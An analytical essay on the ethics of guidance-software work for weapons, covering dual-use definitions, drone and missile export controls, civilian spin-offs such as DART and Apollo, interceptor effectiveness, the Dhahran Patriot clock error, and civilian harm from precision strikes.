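A system's main use can change long after its designers have finished. The US Department of Defense began developing the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973. Bradford Parkinson, the Air Force colonel who ran the programme, gave his staff the aims of dropping five bombs in the same hole and building a cheap receiver. The satellites broadcast a precise signal for the military and a less precise one that anyone could use.

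In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. President Reagan then offered GPS to civil aviation, free of charge, once it was ready. The military wanted to keep the best accuracy for itself, so in 1990 it began adding deliberate errors to the civilian signal, a practice called selective availability, which could put a position wrong by up to about 100 metres. It soon had to switch the errors off for a while, because it was short of military receivers during the Gulf War and many of its soldiers were carrying civilian ones.

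President Clinton ended selective availability in May 2000, which immediately made civilian positions roughly ten times more accurate. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have the feature. By then drivers, farmers, ships' crews and telephone networks depended on GPS, and civilian users far outnumbered military ones. The US military still runs the satellites and uses them to guide bombs.

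What GPS is mainly for therefore depends on the sense of the question and on the date. An engineer who worked on it in 1975 was working on a military system, because military needs explain why it was funded and why its signals were designed as they were. Car navigation later made her work far more beneficial than she had reason to expect, but it didn't change what she had agreed to build. If later uses could change that, nobody could judge a decision to join a weapons project until decades afterwards, and every missile engineer could appeal to a civilian use that might still turn up. An engineer who joins the programme today is in a different position, since most of the people who depend on her work are civilians.

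Riebe, Schmid and Reuter recount in *Creative Uses of IT* that encryption software mattered mostly to armies after the Second World War, and the United States restricted trade in it. Civilian demand grew with the internet, and in the 1990s the government exempted mass-market products from these restrictions. Small-drone autopilots have moved in the opposite direction, from hobby and research projects into weapons.

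### What philosophers mean by dual use

In 2010 the philosopher John Forge, who argues elsewhere against weapons research in general, proposed a definition of dual use that Riebe and colleagues quote in full. An item, which can be knowledge, a technology or an object, is dual use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone can use it in an improvised weapon. In both cases, weapons development must not be the item's "intended or primary purpose".

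This condition is awkward for missile engineers, because a program written to guide a missile fails it. Such a program isn't dual use in Forge's sense, no matter how many parcel drones could run the same code. It is weapons work that happens to have civilian uses. The open-source autopilot, however, fits the definition well.

Seumas Miller, another philosopher, starts from good and harmful uses. In a 2007 paper on the biological sciences, he and Michael Selgelid wrote that the dual-use dilemma arises because the same research can be used for good or harm. The harm is often done by other people who get hold of the results, rather than by the researchers. Miller's later work focuses on weapons of mass destruction, where the possible harm is greatest.

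The two approaches classify some real cases differently. A stalker's drone does harm without being a weapon, so it falls outside Forge's definition, but a test based on good and harmful uses can include it. Riebe and colleagues criticize Forge more generally for leaving out technology that causes harm without being part of a weapon. They add that his definition doesn't separate civilian from military settings, since people also use improvised weapons in civilian life. Guidance for an anti-missile system is a harder case. Forge counts it as weapons development, but someone who asks about good and harmful uses has to decide whether shooting down a missile is a good use. That raises the question of whose missile it is and what the defended side is doing while it is protected.

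Forge's definition is more useful for an engineer who wants to know whether she is doing weapons work, because it focuses on what the work is primarily for. But it gives her no way to find that out, and the "intended" use and the "primary" use can differ, as they did for GPS. What counts as "sufficiently high risk" is also open to dispute. Somebody has to set the level, and whether a piece of software meets it can change even if the code doesn't. A hobby autopilot that posed little risk in 2010 may pose a considerable one now that armies and armed groups know how to use it.

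A different objection, which Riebe and colleagues attribute to Lin, is that information technology shouldn't count as dual use in the way nuclear or biological technology does, because it is general-purpose and not directly harmful. The argument is convincing for a textbook Kalman filter, but hardly for one that an engineer has spent a year adjusting to a particular missile.

### How officials draw the line

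Export officials can't debate the purpose of every shipment, so they rely heavily on measurable features. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, is an informal arrangement under which 35 countries apply common guidelines to exports of missile and drone technology. Its strictest category covers systems that can carry at least 500 kg, roughly the weight of a fairly simple nuclear warhead, over at least 300 km. It also covers their major subsystems and related software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), governments should start from a strong presumption against exporting such systems, whatever their purpose. They have more freedom with a second category, which includes drones that can fly at least 300 km with any payload.

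A cargo drone that carries 600 kg of medical supplies to an island 400 km away therefore meets the same threshold as a long-range missile, while a hobby drone with a grenade attached falls far below it. The regime's members consider purpose separately. They apply the strong presumption of denial to any listed item they judge to be intended for delivering nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and they must be able to require a licence even for unlisted goods that might be meant for this.

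The treatment of large drones shows how much the official category can depend on policy. In 2020 the United States began treating drones in the stricter category as if they belonged to the more lenient one, provided they flew no faster than 800 km/h. *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (Wilson and Swope, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the outgoing administration asked officials to be more flexible in judging individual cases. That September the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, which the regime doesn't cover. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, a US official told Reuters that the change would make the country "the premier drone provider" in place of Turkey and China.

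Some critics want to relax the export rules further. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that selling more capable American missiles and drones to chosen countries is part of the solution to today's security problems. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them for ballistic and cruise missiles. Both sides are arguing about what the United States should sell and to whom. None of the rule changes altered the drones or their software, so how the rules classify a drone is poor evidence of what its designers made it for.

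In the United States, the State Department controls items on the munitions list, which covers weapons and other defence articles. The Commerce Department controls a second list, mainly of dual-use goods, software and technical data, with some less sensitive military items. Officials have to consider an item's design, because many entries apply only to things "specially designed" for a particular use.

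The law firm Steptoe explains how this works for drones in *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*. If a manufacturer designs or modifies a drone for a military customer and adds even one feature, however minor, that it wouldn't also include for civilian buyers, the drone should go through review as a possible military aircraft. This is close to the requirements test, but it depends on whether the feature is military, and a reconnaissance feature can count as well as a lethal one. One exception to the general definition of "specially designed" covers parts and software that their developers made for both controlled and uncontrolled products, if documents from the time of development show this. An engineer's old design notes can therefore decide how the law treats her program, so the stated aim matters more in law than in ethics.

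The most recent American rule on drone exports, which Steptoe describes, came into force on 13 August 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office in charge of these controls, had let companies export commercial drones with less than an hour's endurance without a licence to most of the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. It did so because such drones were widely available from foreign makers. The August rule raised the main endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped resistance to wind gusts as a criterion. Exporters now need no licence to send a civilian drone to most destinations if it flies for less than three hours and less than 300 km, unless it has sensitive equipment on board. The bureau relaxed the controls on the related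 software to match.

A civilian drone with two hours' endurance thus moved into a more lenient class in August without any change to its code. Exporters still need a licence for some military buyers and uses. The rule also keeps tighter controls on drones with certain high-grade motion sensors, thermal cameras or lasers, to stop people from buying a cheap drone just to remove the equipment. As a result, navigation hardware can put an otherwise ordinary drone in a stricter class.

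An exporter who learns that an autopilot needs a Chinese export licence learns very little about whether it is for weapons. China's current rules, which took effect on 18 November 2026, require a licence to export certain drones, engines and drone technologies, as well as autopilots "specially designed for unmanned aircraft", according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). "Specially designed" separates drone autopilots from other equipment, not military autopilots from civilian ones. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the items clearly have both military and civilian uses. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, adds that the changes tighten control of some higher-risk items and simplify exports of products that civilians now use widely.

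The missile regime's list includes satellite-navigation receivers for aircraft if they can work out their position at speeds above 600 metres per second. An airliner cruises at about 250, so the limit doesn't affect it, while a long-range ballistic missile flies far faster than the limit. An older rule of thumb combined a speed of about 515 metres per second with an altitude of 18 km, but some manufacturers made their receivers shut down when either figure was exceeded. Hobbyists' weather balloons therefore lost their signal above 18 km even though they were barely moving. A small attack drone flies low and slowly enough to stay within all of these limits.

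Whether software needs an export licence can depend more on how it is released than on what it does. Riebe and colleagues note that the European Union leaves software in the public domain off its control list. In the United States, the dual-use regulations generally don't apply to software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, except for some encryption and for files that can be used to make firearms on a 3D printer. An open-source drone autopilot can therefore be exempt, while a company that keeps nearly identical code private may need a licence to export it. Under the stricter rules for weapons, an employee of a missile company can't make its guidance code exempt by posting it online, and would probably be breaking the law by doing so.

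The publication exemption protects open research. Without it, many ordinary exchanges between programmers in different countries would need a licence. An engineer who defends her work by saying that it is published or needs no licence has shown that she may lawfully share it, not that it is harmless.

### Where companies draw it

Companies also need to tell general products from weapons work, and Bowne asked some of them how they do it. His thesis, finished in 2023 and posted online in 2025, is about why commercial AI firms do or don't work with the US Department of Defense. He surveyed business decision-makers at such firms and then interviewed 15 of them. Nearly all discussed ethics, but none called military use an absolute obstacle for their firm.

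Several interviewees separated products with both civilian and military uses from products made specifically for combat. One, at a large firm, said it would probably refuse requests to "build things of a uniquely military capability". Cars would be fine, but tanks probably wouldn't. The firm was willing to supply translation, image recognition and rugged computers for field use. If the military then put a particular vision model on one of those computers and flew it on a drone, the interviewee said, "that's up to you".

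Others set different limits or none. Several people from start-ups said their firms would not be comfortable supplying technology for lethal use, even with a human in control. The majority would accept a contract that could lead to lethal effects. One chief executive wanted the military to have the best weapons and thought other AI firms were unreasonably averse to the department. One interviewee worried that a firm would lose its commercial customers if its AI contributed to killing, even indirectly through surveillance.

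Fifteen interviews can show how people in the industry reason, but not how common each view is. The interviewees also had reasons to sound cooperative, because they were describing their own firms' conduct to Bowne, who was serving in the US military and wanted to help the department attract such firms.

The distinction between cars and tanks works well for physical products, because a tank needs parts that no car has. It works less well for image recognition, because a firm can supply nearly the whole program, leave the training images to the customer, and truthfully say that it never built anything uniquely military. The firm may still know what the customer intends to do with the program. Engineers at the large firm can use its line to tell what they are building, but an engineer who has heard about the drone also knows how her work is meant to be used.

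## Whether guidance built for weapons has uses that are not evil

Guidance software written mainly for a weapon can still do some good. Wiener denied this in his 1947 letter, writing that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would protect nobody at home. People who disagree with him usually point either to spacecraft and other civilian machines whose designers learned from missile work, or to missiles that shoot down other missiles. The difference matters to an engineer deciding about a job, because a civilian spin-off shows that the knowledge is useful but doesn't make the original missile less harmful. If interceptors work, however, some missiles do good as weapons, and Wiener's claim is false.

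### From missile guidance to an asteroid

On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. The mission, called the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), tested whether a collision could change an asteroid's path, in case people ever need to deflect one heading for us.

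The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland built the DART spacecraft and wrote its steering software, SMART Nav. According to APL, its engineers drew on "decades of missile-guidance expertise". The software had to work without help from Earth because, as Rehm explains in *SMART Nav*, sending a command and receiving confirmation that it had worked would have taken a minute and a half, and DART covered about 550 km in that time.

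SMART Nav took control of DART four hours and five minutes before it hit Dimorphos. About once a second, the software processed a new camera image. It found the blobs of light that could be asteroids, calculated the center of each, and chose the smaller one. Then it predicted where Dimorphos would be relative to DART's course and worked out whether firing the thrusters was worth the fuel.

*Double Asteroid Redirection Test*, an early description of the mission by Atchison, Dong and colleagues, called DART an "interceptor" and its steering method "derived from proportional navigation". The software estimated how far DART would miss by if it never fired its thrusters again, a distance called the zero-effort miss, and tried to reduce it to zero. For the delivery drone returning to its truck, the zero-effort miss was 20 m.

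DART had to make its corrections early because its thrusters were so weak. They could accelerate it sideways at only about one ten-thousandth of gravity, or 0.001 m/s². It began to manoeuvre towards Dimorphos 50 minutes (3,000 seconds) before the impact. If it had fired its thrusters continuously from then on, it could have moved sideways by

½ × acceleration × time² = ½ × 0.001 × 3,000² = 4,500 m

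DART's camera first picked out Dimorphos as a separate object 73 minutes before impact. The spacecraft kept heading for Didymos, the larger asteroid, until 50 minutes before impact. A course change begun with one minute left could have moved it by less than 2 m.

The spacecraft struck within 25 m of the middle of Dimorphos, at 6.1 km per second. Before the impact, Dimorphos took about 11 hours and 55 minutes to go around Didymos. Afterwards it took about 33 minutes less. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. If Dimorphos had simply absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, the change would have been roughly 7 minutes, but the impact also threw rock back into space, and this pushed the asteroid forward like the exhaust of a rocket. Scientists measure the effect with a ratio:

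β = momentum the asteroid gained ÷ momentum the spacecraft brought

A β of 1 would mean that the rock thrown off by the impact added nothing to the push on the asteroid. For DART, β was between 2.4 and 4.9, depending on the mass of Dimorphos, which is still uncertain.

The team could draw on missile experience, but it didn't have a finished program to reuse. Mark Jensenius, a guidance engineer on the team, told Rehm that the equations for knocking an object out of the sky look much like those for knocking an asteroid off course. But a missile is nimble, often steers with fins and reaches its target within an hour, whereas DART had to save fuel over several hours. The team ran between 10,000 and 20,000 simulations of the last four hours, with asteroids shaped like potatoes, dog bones and a rubber duck, and DART frequently missed in the early runs.

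### Polaris and Apollo

The Apollo Moon flights owed more to a particular weapon, Polaris, a nuclear missile that the US Navy carried in submarines. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, under the engineer Charles Stark Draper, began developing its guidance system in 1957, and the navy deployed it in 1960, according to the Computer History Museum's *Polaris Guidance System Mark 2, Model 1 exterior case*. The laboratory took on the guidance and navigation system for Apollo in 1961, according to MIT's *Instrumentation Laboratory Background*.

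Draper, the laboratory's successor, confirms that the Apollo engineers built on the Polaris work. The Computer History Museum's *Apollo Guidance Computer with designer Eldon Hall* traces the hardware design of Apollo's onboard computer to work on the missile's computer. Hall, who led the hardware team, also persuaded NASA to use integrated circuits. The Apollo computer served on 15 crewed flights, and MIT's *Apollo Moon Landing* counts six lunar landings among them. Meanwhile the laboratory, which later became a target of protests, went on improving Polaris, and a later version could fly 2,500 nautical miles (4,600 km), about twice as far as the first.

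An engineer who joined the Polaris project in 1957 had agreed to work on a nuclear missile. Apollo did not change that, just as car navigation did not change the purpose of early work on GPS. Apollo and DART are good evidence that studying or teaching guidance is not wrong in itself. They are much weaker evidence that it is acceptable to work on a weapons contract, because the customer is paying for the weapon.

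She could reply that a weapons contract also produces trained people and new techniques, and that some of them will foreseeably end up in civilian work. This is a fair point, but its weight depends on what would have happened without the contract:

credit for reuse = civilian benefit with the weapons work − civilian benefit without it

A critic can answer that civilian money could have paid for the same knowledge, so weapons work deserves almost no credit for it. Some evidence supports this. NASA researchers made the Kalman filter practical while planning a flight to the Moon. SMART Nav began as an internal project at the laboratory, and NASA, a civilian agency, paid roughly $260 million to develop and operate DART and another $67 million to launch it.

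But in 1961 NASA needed a laboratory that could already build guidance systems, and it found one that had just finished work on a missile. The laboratory's staff had been trained with military money, and civilian money could probably not have trained them soon enough for a Moon landing within the decade. So the weapons work mostly saved time, which matters more for some projects than others. Delaying DART by a few years would have done little harm because no asteroid was on its way, but the same delay with a dangerous asteroid approaching could have led to the destruction of a city.

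The argument from spin-offs is also weaker for an engineer today than it was in the 1950s, because she can often work on the civilian use directly. Michelle Chen, who led the SMART Nav team, expects the same method to help spacecraft fly past small, distant objects that nobody has seen up close. An engineer can help develop that use without working on missiles first.

### How many missiles interceptors stop

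Interceptors are a better answer to Wiener, provided they work. Governments usually report how well they work as a percentage:

interception rate = missiles destroyed ÷ missiles counted

Both numbers are open to dispute. Take Iron Dome, which Israel introduced in 2011 mainly to stop short-range rockets. Armstrong (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel*, used official figures to estimate what happened to the 2,968 rockets that reached Israel from Gaza during the 2014 war. About 595 fell to interceptors, 120 hit populated areas and 2,253 landed elsewhere. The interception rate can therefore be either of these:

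595 ÷ 2,968 = 20 per cent of all arriving rockets

595 ÷ (595 + 120) = 83 per cent of rockets heading for populated areas

Another report put the rate at 92 per cent, because it counted only the rockets and mortar shells that Iron Dome had tried to stop. The 20 per cent figure makes the system look worse than it was, since the batteries are supposed to ignore rockets that will land in a field.

Two American critics, Theodore Postol and Richard Lloyd, also disputed the top number. An interceptor can tear a rocket's casing but leave the warhead intact, so it still explodes when it lands. Lloyd estimated from photographs and videos of the interceptors' approach that 30 to 40 per cent of attempts worked, and Postol put the figure below 5 per cent. Supporters of Iron Dome replied that the Israeli military had better footage than the amateur videos the critics had used.

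Armstrong used insurance claims and casualties instead of the videos. Sirens and shelters protect people but not buildings, while interceptors protect both. If shelters alone had improved, casualties per rocket should have fallen while property claims stayed about the same. He estimated that Iron Dome stopped less than 32 per cent of the dangerous rockets in a shorter war in 2012, but between 59 and 75 per cent in 2014. The Israeli military had claimed about 85 per cent for 2012. Armstrong's method is indirect, and he accepts that it can show only correlation. He also estimates that without interceptors, shelters and Israel's other countermeasures, rocket casualties in 2014 could have been more than fifty times higher. Even if much of that reduction came from shelters, Iron Dome protected a good many people in 2014, unless Postol's very low estimate is correct.

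Patriot, an American system built to shoot down aircraft, has a more embarrassing record. During the 1991 Gulf War it faced Iraqi Scuds, which are ballistic missiles. The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992) recalls that President Bush visited the factory and announced, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" By April 1992 the Army was claiming success rates of about 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent in Israel. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found strong evidence of a kill in only about 9 per cent of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16 per cent. The Army hadn't collected the data needed to tell whether the rest had failed. Scuds also tended to break up on their own, which could look like a successful interception.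 GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) records that Postol, who had studied 140 television videos, concluded that Patriot had destroyed no Scud warheads.

Recent official figures are much higher. After Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, the Israeli defence ministry reported that it had stopped 86 per cent of Iran's ballistic missiles. It estimated that this had prevented more than $15 billion in damage, according to FDD (2025), a think tank in Washington. Twenty-eight civilians died. According to Janes, a defence publisher, Israel relies on other interceptors against ballistic missiles and uses Iron Dome mainly against rockets and drones.

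BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* tested the ministry's interception rate by allowing for missiles that failed on their own. Iran launched about 550 missiles, and between 59 and 64 struck Israeli soil. If a quarter of the 550 malfunctioned, the defenders must have stopped 84 to 86 per cent of the remaining 412 or so. But about half of Iran's missiles had malfunctioned in an earlier attack. If half also failed in 2025, the interception rate falls to about 77 to 79 per cent, still a large majority.

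In 2026 the United States and Israel fought another war with Iran. Armstrong (2026), in *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*, reports that Israel faced about 450 Iranian missiles in the first four weeks and said it had intercepted 92 per cent. Twenty people in Israel died, or about 4 for every hundred missiles. That is at least four times the death rate from rockets in earlier conflicts with Gaza and Lebanon, despite the high interception rate. Some Iranian missiles carried enough explosive to destroy a building, so even a few that got through could do great harm.

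Outsiders can't check most of these claims. Federico Borsari, a defence analyst, said in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles* that Israel had published only fragmentary data. By 10 March the United Arab Emirates was claiming to have stopped 99 per cent of missiles and 94 per cent of drones. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that other Gulf states published different kinds of counts, so readers can't simply compare countries.

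An interceptor can also hurt the people underneath it. On 9 March 2026 an explosion damaged homes in a Bahraini neighbourhood. *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, by Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, concluded that an American-operated Patriot interceptor had probably caused most of the damage. Bahrain and the United States had first blamed an Iranian drone. Bahrain later acknowledged that a Patriot was involved but said it had stopped a drone in mid-air and prevented further casualties. Politis' *Patriot Missile Likely Behind Bahrain Blast, Analysis Suggests* notes that nobody has produced public evidence of the drone.

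Ukraine's reported interception rates cover different weapons and periods. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports an overall rate of 90 per cent for March, which includes drones. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports a rate of 8 per cent for ballistic and hypersonic missiles between September and November. That rate is based on the air force's count of 26 interceptions and an estimate by open-source researchers that Russia had launched 331 such missiles.

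The low figure doesn't show that Patriot's guidance is bad, because a shortage of interceptors would also lower it. According to Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026), Ukraine says that only Patriot can stop this kind of missile, and that it has too few launchers and interceptors. The war with Iran had used up large numbers of interceptors. The New Voice of Ukraine, citing the Financial Times, adds that the Pentagon was delaying about 60 interceptors, some of which European countries had already paid for.

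These records show that Wiener was wrong to claim that guided missiles can't protect civilians, although they don't support every percentage that governments have announced. Whether an interceptor is defensive depends partly on how people use it, as with anti-aircraft guns. Associated Press reports that Russia has fired S-300 and S-400 air-defence missiles at targets on the ground. A drone built for attack may also protect a city, since Ukraine tries to destroy Russian launchers before they can fire.

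### Whether a shield makes its owner readier to attack

Even an interceptor that works perfectly could do harm by making war more likely. Columbia University's *Ethics II*, a lecture for computer science students, sets out this objection for nuclear missiles. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first. The lecture credits this arrangement, called mutually assured destruction, with preventing nuclear war for about 70 years.

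Suppose that two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and that one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. If its rival strikes first with everything, the shield makes little difference:

1,000 − 100 = 900 missiles get through

But if the owner of the shield strikes first and destroys 900 of the rival's missiles on the ground, only 100 remain for the counterattack:

100 − 100 = 0 missiles get through

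A missile shield is very useful to a country that attacks first but nearly useless to one that waits, so its owner has a reason to strike first, and a rival who understands this has a reason to strike even earlier. This was one of the reasons the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 that drastically limited such defences.

The main reply is that a first strike rarely destroys that much. If 300 of the rival's missiles are on submarines that nobody can find, at least 200 will still get through the shield, more than enough to deter an attack. The lecture also raises the possibility of a limited shield, too small to affect the balance with Russia but large enough to stop an accidental launch or a few missiles from a smaller country.

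Deterrence also complicates Wiener's claim. If the threat of retaliation prevented a nuclear war, then Polaris, the kind of missile Wiener said could protect nobody, protected American civilians without anyone firing it at an enemy. Someone who agrees with him can answer that this protection depended on being ready to kill millions of foreign civilians indiscriminately. That is a serious objection to Polaris, but it doesn't apply to a missile that can only hit other missiles.

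A missile defense against conventional weapons may even give its owner less reason to attack. In an earlier study that Space War describes, Armstrong calculated how many Israeli casualties an invasion of Gaza would prevent. If Iron Dome worked as well as Israel claimed, it stopped so many rockets that an invasion became six to eight times less valuable to Israel. If it worked as badly as its critics believed, the value of an invasion changed little.

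This shows what a government would gain by invading, not whether it will invade. Israel sent ground troops into Gaza in 2014 while Iron Dome was in service. The 2026 war fits the objection better, since American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iran while interceptors stopped most of the missiles Iran fired at Israel. But nobody can say whether the two governments would have held back without the interceptors.

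The objection is therefore convincing for a large shield against another nuclear power's missiles, but much less so for a system that protects towns from short-range rockets. According to the lecture, programmers may not be qualified to judge such matters, which involve game theory, psychology, diplomacy and perhaps secret intelligence, but someone with a job offer has to decide anyway.

### The clock error at Dhahran

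The same lecture warns that nobody can fully test missile-defence software, because its behaviour depends on the exact timing of events in a real attack. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 people. The Patriot battery that was supposed to protect the area didn't fire.

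GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the system kept time. After Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The radar then processed signals only from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. The system treated the object as a Scud and kept tracking it only if it appeared in the range gate.

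The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as whole numbers, and had to convert this count into seconds for the prediction. A binary computer can't store one-tenth exactly, just as nobody can write one-third exactly as a decimal. Patriot's computer, based on a design from the 1970s, had room for only 24 binary digits. The tiny part that it left out added up with every tick of the clock. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error was 0.3433 seconds:

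error per tick = 0.3433 ÷ 3,600,000 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

A third of a second is a long time for a Scud. The audit's figures imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, so the range gate was in the wrong place by

0.3433 × 2,000 ≈ 687 metres

| Hours since the system was switched on | Clock error (seconds) | Error in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
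| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the Scud would fall outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

This had not mattered much in the job engineers had designed Patriot for. They expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours so that the enemy couldn't find it. In the Gulf it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

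The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. A shift of 50 per cent would be enough to lose a Scud. Officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but didn't use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because they assumed nobody would leave a system on for so long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

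The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (The Seattle Times, 1991) reports that Army documents show it had arrived in Saudi Arabia on the 24th. Both dates can be right, since the Army still had to carry the tape to each battery.

Correct software might not have saved all 28 soldiers. Patriot's record in that war is doubtful, and an interceptor might have missed, but the error took away whatever chance they had. The traditional rules of war also allow an enemy to attack soldiers, whereas Wiener was writing about civilians. But the same system, with the same clock, was defending Israeli cities.

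Refusing to work on an interceptor can also have victims if nobody else does the work in time. They are harder to identify than the dead at Dhahran because nobody can know which missiles a better or earlier program would have stopped. Ukraine's shortage of interceptors gives some idea of the harm done when protection is missing, although supply and politics caused that shortage, rather than engineers refusing the work. Doing protective work badly is also dangerous because people may rely on a defence that doesn't work. An employer who knows that an engineer has refused can look for someone else, but the crew at Dhahran believed their defence was working and had no reason to look for another.

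## Whether more accurate weapons spare civilians

Most guided weapons are for attacking things on the ground, not for stopping other missiles. The most common moral defence of guidance work on these weapons, often made by the engineers themselves, is that wars will happen anyway and civilians are safer when bombs land where the crews aim them. Bombs that miss do endanger civilians, but many of the civilians who have died in recent air wars were killed by weapons that hit exactly what they were aimed at.

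### Fewer bombs and smaller ones

Meilinger (2015), in *Sanctuary from Above*, defends airpower as "probably the most discriminate weapon that exists". That defence rests on accuracy, which engineers usually express as the circular error probable (CEP). The US Department of Defense's glossary entry *circular error probable* defines this as the radius of the circle within which half the shots should fall. Half of all bombs with a CEP of 50 m, for example, land within 50 m of the aim point, and the rest land farther away.

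Suppose that the misses follow a bell curve, scatter evenly in all directions and centre on the aim point. The chance that one bomb lands within a distance R of the aim point is then:

hit probability = 1 − 2^−(R/CEP)²

When R equals the CEP, this gives one-half, as the definition requires. Now take a building that a bomb will destroy if it lands within 10 m of the centre. With a CEP of 50 m, the chance is:

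1 − 2^−(10/50)² = 1 − 2^−0.04 ≈ 2.7 per cent

A commander who wants a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit needs 84 bombs, because the chance that all 84 miss is 0.9727 multiplied by itself 84 times, or just under 10 per cent. About 82 of the bombs will miss the building, and 42 will land more than 50 m away, perhaps on other people's homes. With a CEP of 5 m, the chance is:

1 − 2^−(10/5)² = 1 − 2^−4 ≈ 94 per cent

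One accurate bomb therefore does better than 84 inaccurate ones.

A more accurate weapon can also be smaller. The distance at which a blast wrecks buildings grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so a bomb with one-eighth of the explosive does the same damage over half the distance and a quarter of the area. The Conversation gives the example of the Hellfire, a 100-pound (45 kg) laser-guided missile designed to destroy tanks. It carried 20 pounds (9 kg) of explosive, and recent versions carry less to reduce the danger to civilians.

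Some of the best evidence for the defence comes from Human Rights Watch, which often criticises air strikes. Its *Conduct of the Air War* covers the American and British invasion of Iraq in 2003. Nearly two-thirds of the 29,199 bombs used in that invasion were guided, compared with 8 per cent in the 1991 Gulf War and about a third in Yugoslavia in 1999. After a month of research in Iraq, the organisation concluded that the bombing had done little harm to civilians in most cases.

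Guidance was only part of what spared civilians. The air forces also bombed at night, when fewer people were on the streets, used fuses that kept most of the blast inside the target, and chose angles of attack with schools and hospitals in mind. But these precautions depend on accuracy, because choosing an angle to protect a school does little good if the bomb may land 50 m to either side.

### A precise hit in the wrong place

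The formula measures how far a bomb lands from the aim point, and says nothing about whether anyone should have aimed there. Attackers also make errors in locating the target. If these errors follow a bell curve too, and are unrelated to those of the weapon, the two combine like this:

total error = √(location error² + guidance error²)

With a location error of 50 m and a guidance error of 5 m, the total error is 50.2 m, and the chance of hitting the building is back to about 2.7 per cent. If an engineer then cut the guidance error from 5 m to 1 m, the total error would fall by 24 cm.

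Something like this happened in Iraq in 2003. The United States made 50 air strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none of them killed its intended target. In just four of these strikes, Human Rights Watch counted 42 dead civilians. American forces had relied largely on signals from satellite phones, whose built-in positioning was accurate only to within 100 m. The caller could have been anywhere in a circle of about 31,400 square metres. If every spot in the circle was equally likely, even a flawless bomb aimed at the centre had only this chance of landing within 10 m of the phone:

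10² ÷ 100² = 1 per cent

The military also used informants, but they proved just as unreliable, and the military did not check the results well enough to notice that the method was failing. A Pentagon official who had not yet read the findings told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, that targeted attacks could shorten a war by removing its leaders. That is a reasonable argument for strikes that work, but these strikes did not remove any leaders.

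Azmat Khan, a New York Times journalist, later obtained 1,311 of the Pentagon's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, covering strikes from 2014 to early 2018, for a 2021 investigation that appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. The military accepted that it had probably harmed civilians in 216 of them, and the newspaper visited the sites of 60 of those 216 cases. The bombs usually hit their aim points, and civilians died mostly because of what the attackers had failed to see or understand.

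| What went wrong | In the Pentagon's records | At the sites the newspaper visited |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers mistook civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, but nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Attackers did not notice civilians | About a fifth of cases | 37% of cases, and nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
| The strike set off explosives at the target | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |
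| Someone entered the area after the weapon was on its way | Over half of cases, but 10% of casualties | No figure |

The categories overlap, and the sites were not a random sample. These records also can't show how often strikes go wrong, because they include only strikes that somebody complained about or questioned. An earlier study by Khan and a sociologist is better for that. They investigated 103 air strikes in one part of northern Iraq, and one in five killed a civilian, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. That was 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed.

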